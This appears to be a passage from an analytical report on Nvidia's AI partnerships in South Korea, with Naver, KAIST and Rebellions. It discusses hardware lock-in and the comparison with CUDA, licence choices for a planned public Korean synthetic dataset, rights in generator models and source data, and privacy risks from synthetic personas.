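Nvidia's dealings with Naver show how it can offer a free model and sell hardware to the same company. In June 2026, Naver and NVIDIA (2026) announced that Naver was fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's open model with 550 billion parameters, on its own data to improve its HyperCLOVA X models. Naver also committed to expanding its data centre in Sejong with DSX, Nvidia's design for large AI facilities, which includes chips, networking and software.

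The expansion was to start at 55 megawatts, but in July the partners raised the figure to 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 GPUs. AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory* puts the cost at $10 billion, of which Nvidia will invest $1 billion and the investment firm Brookfield up to $9 billion. The whole KAIST collaboration is worth 3 percent of that $10 billion.

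In October 2025, months before Nemotron 3 Ultra came out, Naver was already planning to buy more than 60,000 Nvidia GPUs, so the free model probably didn't win Nvidia this business by itself. But the model gives Naver another reason to stay with Nvidia.

Three days after the joint announcement, NAVER Cloud (2026) gave a different account of HyperCLOVA X, writing that it trains the model from scratch on its own data and owns and controls it. A fine-tuned HyperCLOVA X would be a modified Nemotron, because fine-tuning starts from a finished model's parameters. If Naver trains from scratch, starting with random parameters, it would be borrowing only Nvidia's methods and software. The two accounts could refer to different models in the HyperCLOVA X family. Naver Cloud also has a reason to stress its independence, because the science ministry had disqualified it from the national model contest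 for using parts of a Chinese model.

### The comparison with CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Nvidia gives it away, but programs written for it don't run on other companies' chips without changes. Researchers and companies have built a huge amount of AI software on CUDA. Critics call this lock-in because a company that wants to switch to another chipmaker may have to replace some of that software, test the results and retrain its engineers. The rival's chips then have to be cheap enough, or good enough, to justify the work.

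Digital Today argues that Nvidia is repeating the strategy in South Korea by offering free models, data and software tools that work most efficiently on Nvidia hardware. Developers such as Naver, Kakao and LG would have to weigh the convenience of adapting Nemotron against the risk of long-term dependence. The article also argues that the strategy conflicts with the government's policy of "sovereign AI", under which the country's AI should be built on its own language, data and infrastructure.

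KAIST professor Jang Young-jae has made a similar criticism of Nvidia's work on AI for robots and vehicles, saying that the company was trying to build its own ecosystem in that field and ultimately lock users in (Choi, 2026, *Jensen Huang Departs After 'AI Alliance' Talks... "Securing Core Technology Is Crucial"*).

In reply, Kim Hyun-woo compares Nemotron to one tree in a forest that, as Jie quotes Kim, "needs different kinds of trees growing together". This is a good answer to the worry that every Korean model will become a version of Nemotron. It doesn't address the worry about chips, because a dozen different Korean models could all depend on the same chip supplier.

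### How strong the ties are

A text dataset creates the weakest tie to Nvidia, because developers can train on it with chips from AMD, Google or Intel. Digital Today expects developers to feel more pressure to adopt Nvidia's tools and chips as they use more of its data, but doesn't explain how a text dataset would cause this. LG AI Research is a counterexample, at least for models. According to Kim, it used Nvidia's Korean personas for K-Exaone 2.5, one of LG's own models.

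People may still choose Nvidia's services because they are convenient. According to the tutorial on Hugging Face, the personas work with any software for building agents, but its example code sends the finished prompt to a Nemotron model on Nvidia's online service. A beginner who copies the code becomes an Nvidia user within about 20 minutes, though an experienced team can easily replace those few lines.

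Nemotron models are more closely tied to Nvidia's hardware. Anyone can download them, but according to Digital Today, Nvidia designed Nemotron 3 around NVLink 72, a system that lets 72 of its GPUs use one another's memory. A developer who moved to other chips could keep using the model, but it might run more slowly. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* states that the company's NeMo tools work with other companies' models as well as Nemotron, which gives developers a choice of models but not necessarily of chips.

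Computing creates a stronger tie, and KAIST's earlier centre with Intel and Naver is evidence of this. Intel wanted to build an open alternative to CUDA-centred AI development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Intel, and KAIST AI Joint Research Center Establishment MOU*. Intel provided its Gaudi 2 chips to 22 university labs. After about a year, the labs had published 15 papers, submitted 25 more and released over 30 open-source projects, according to Financial News' *Naver, Intel, KAIST "Proving the Possibility of an AI Ecosystem"* (2025). One KAIST professor said the centre's software for running language models processed up to 1.2 times as many tokens on Gaudi 2 as an Nvidia A100 could. The comparison favours Intel's chip because the A100 was five years old by then.

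These results show that Korean researchers can work without Nvidia's chips if someone supplies alternatives. They also suggest that researchers write software for whatever hardware a sponsor provides. In May 2025 the partners had not decided whether to continue the centre after its first phase ended that August. The joint lab's researchers can expect five years of Nvidia computing, so they will have little reason to make their code run well on other chips. Kim's plan to share training methods as well as data could reduce the problem, provided the lab publishes code that also runs on them.

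Nvidia's chips have few Korean alternatives. Kan and colleagues judge that the Korean chip companies Rebellions and FuriosaAI are behind Nvidia and AMD in software and scale of deployment. On 9 November, the day before Kim's briefing, Nvidia, SK Telecom and Rebellions agreed to connect Rebellions' chips with Nvidia GPUs in SK Telecom's data centres. They plan to use NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for linking other companies' chips to its systems, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026). The deal could bring a Korean chip into large data centres, but the chip would depend on Nvidia's technology to work there.

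The ties Nvidia forms through researchers' careers are the hardest to measure. Funding ten researchers a year for five years would pay for 50 researcher-years, and each researcher will have the chance to intern at Nvidia. They don't have to take jobs there, but they will learn its tools and get to know its staff, and some will go on to teach students of their own. Nvidia is also planning technology centres with KAIST's mechanical engineering department and with Seoul National University, and both will involve work with Nemotron.

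Most of this dependence would exist even without the million samples, because a Korean startup that did not download them would still have to rent computing power, most likely on Nvidia chips.

### What "public" could mean

The joint lab has not announced a licence, and the terms of earlier Korean releases vary considerably. Nvidia published Nemotron-Personas-Korea under CC BY 4.0, a standard licence that lets anyone in any country copy, alter and sell the material as long as they credit the source and indicate any changes. The publisher can't withdraw these rights from someone who follows the terms.

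Nvidia released the extended edition the same month under different terms. It has 51 data fields instead of 26, and the additional ones include income, housing, blood pressure and smoking. Nvidia's documentation says that anyone may use this edition for free, including commercially, but only under the company's own Dataset License Agreement, which may not include a right to republish the data.

The science ministry took a third approach with its AI Hub datasets. They are free, but 최 reports that they are meant for users in South Korea. Some of the files can only be used in a secure online workspace.

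To see the practical difference, suppose a startup in Busan wants to rewrite the lab's samples in the local dialect, train a paid chatbot on them and publish the rewritten versions:

| Terms | Train a paid chatbot | Publish the rewritten samples | Use by a university in Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Yes, with credit | Yes |
| Terms like those of the extended personas | Yes | Only if the agreement allows it | Yes, under the same agreement |
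| Terms like AI Hub's | Probably, since companies are eligible | Uncertain | Probably not |

A licence like CC BY 4.0 would best fit Kim's aim of serving Korean developers in general. A less generous option, modelled on Nvidia's two editions, would be for the lab to publish a basic collection under an open licence and a richer one under stricter terms. Kim has not mentioned any such plan.

### Rights in the model and the sources

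Users can rely on a dataset's licence only if the publisher had the right to grant it. For synthetic data, that right depends partly on the terms of the model that generated it. Nvidia generated its Korean personas with Google's Gemma-4-31B, whose Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and doesn't restrict what people do with the model's output. Some commercial AI services forbid customers from using their output to train competing models. If the joint lab used one of those services, a Korean company could download the samples under a permissive licence and still face a legal dispute over how they were made.

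Models that developers call open can have conditions too. Kan and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which any business earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models needs a separate agreement to offer. This condition covers hosting, not training data, but it shows why the lab will have to read the licence of every model it uses. If the lab uses several models for variety, it could label each sample with the model that wrote it, so that a cautious company could remove samples from models with unsuitable terms.

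A similar problem arises with the source material for Nvidia's personas, which includes a 2024 food consumption survey by the Korea Rural Economic Institute. The survey's license, Type 4 of the Korea Open Government License, forbids both commercial use and alteration, yet Nvidia allows commercial use of the personas. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the license, because copyright generally protects a report's wording and not the facts in it, and a persona who likes pajeon doesn't copy the survey's wording.

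That defence would be weaker for longer documents. If the lab's "limited information" turned out to be newspaper articles or textbook chapters, a generator model's output might follow the originals closely enough to infringe copyright. Laws and official statistics would be safer starting points.

### Invented people and real ones

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act covers information about living people who can be identified from it. The country also has an official guide to generating synthetic data. According to the tutorial on Hugging Face, Nvidia's personas follow the guide's approach, contain no personally identifiable information and take account of the act. These claims come from the dataset's promoters, and saying that the personas take account of the act is a weaker assurance than a regulator's decision that they comply with it.

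The personas can still resemble real people by chance. About 79 percent of the records share a full name with at least one other record. Several real 67-year-old women named Kim Young-sook may well live in Busan's Saha-gu. If the extended edition gave its invented Kim Young-sook high blood pressure, that would reveal nothing about the real women, because the program drew the detail from statistics.

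A leak of real personal data would be more serious. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, so a generator could reproduce a real person's address or medical history in an invented letter. The web search that found no real people behind 1,000 Privasis profiles is reassuring, but a sample that size could miss rare cases. If 0.3 percent of all profiles matched a real person, a sample of 1,000 would contain no matches about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a million records would include 3,000 that matched real people.

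The lab could easily reduce the risk by searching its samples for phone numbers and resident registration numbers, which have fixed formats. It would need stricter checks if it started from real documents, such as complaints to a housing office. Changing a tenant's name would not be enough if the complaint still gave the building, the date of the leak and the tenant's illness, because neighbours could work out who wrote it.

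### Intellectual property and industry partners

In November, the lab had not yet settled the intellectual property terms. These could determine who owns the filtering software and any patents, whether Nvidia can use results before publication, and whether KAIST may license them to a rival chipmaker. The terms will matter less for the million samples once the lab has published those samples under an open licence.

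They will matter more for the later industry-specific datasets, for which the lab had not yet chosen partners. Lim Woo-hyung, who leads LG AI Research, said in June that Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft had all offered to develop AI systems if LG supplied manufacturing data. Lim urged Korean companies to consider how far to cooperate and what to protect, according to Shin (2026), in *Lim Woo-hyung, Director of LG AI Research*. A factory's records of defects can reveal how it makes its products. A manufacturer might let the joint lab study such records but not publish them, so the later datasets could be much less public than the first.

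Kim thinks building Korean research capacity matters more than keeping foreign competitors away from the data. A reasonable objection is that KAIST is a public university, and Korean taxpayers might not want its work to improve American and Chinese models for free. The government restricted access to the AI Hub data, which it had paid for.

But a restriction would do little to hold back the largest foreign developers. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford to generate a million Korean documents and hire Korean readers to check them. The restriction would mainly affect small foreign developers and universities, including those that work with Korean researchers. Open access also suits Nvidia, the lab's sponsor, because developers abroad who train on the data will probably need its chips too.
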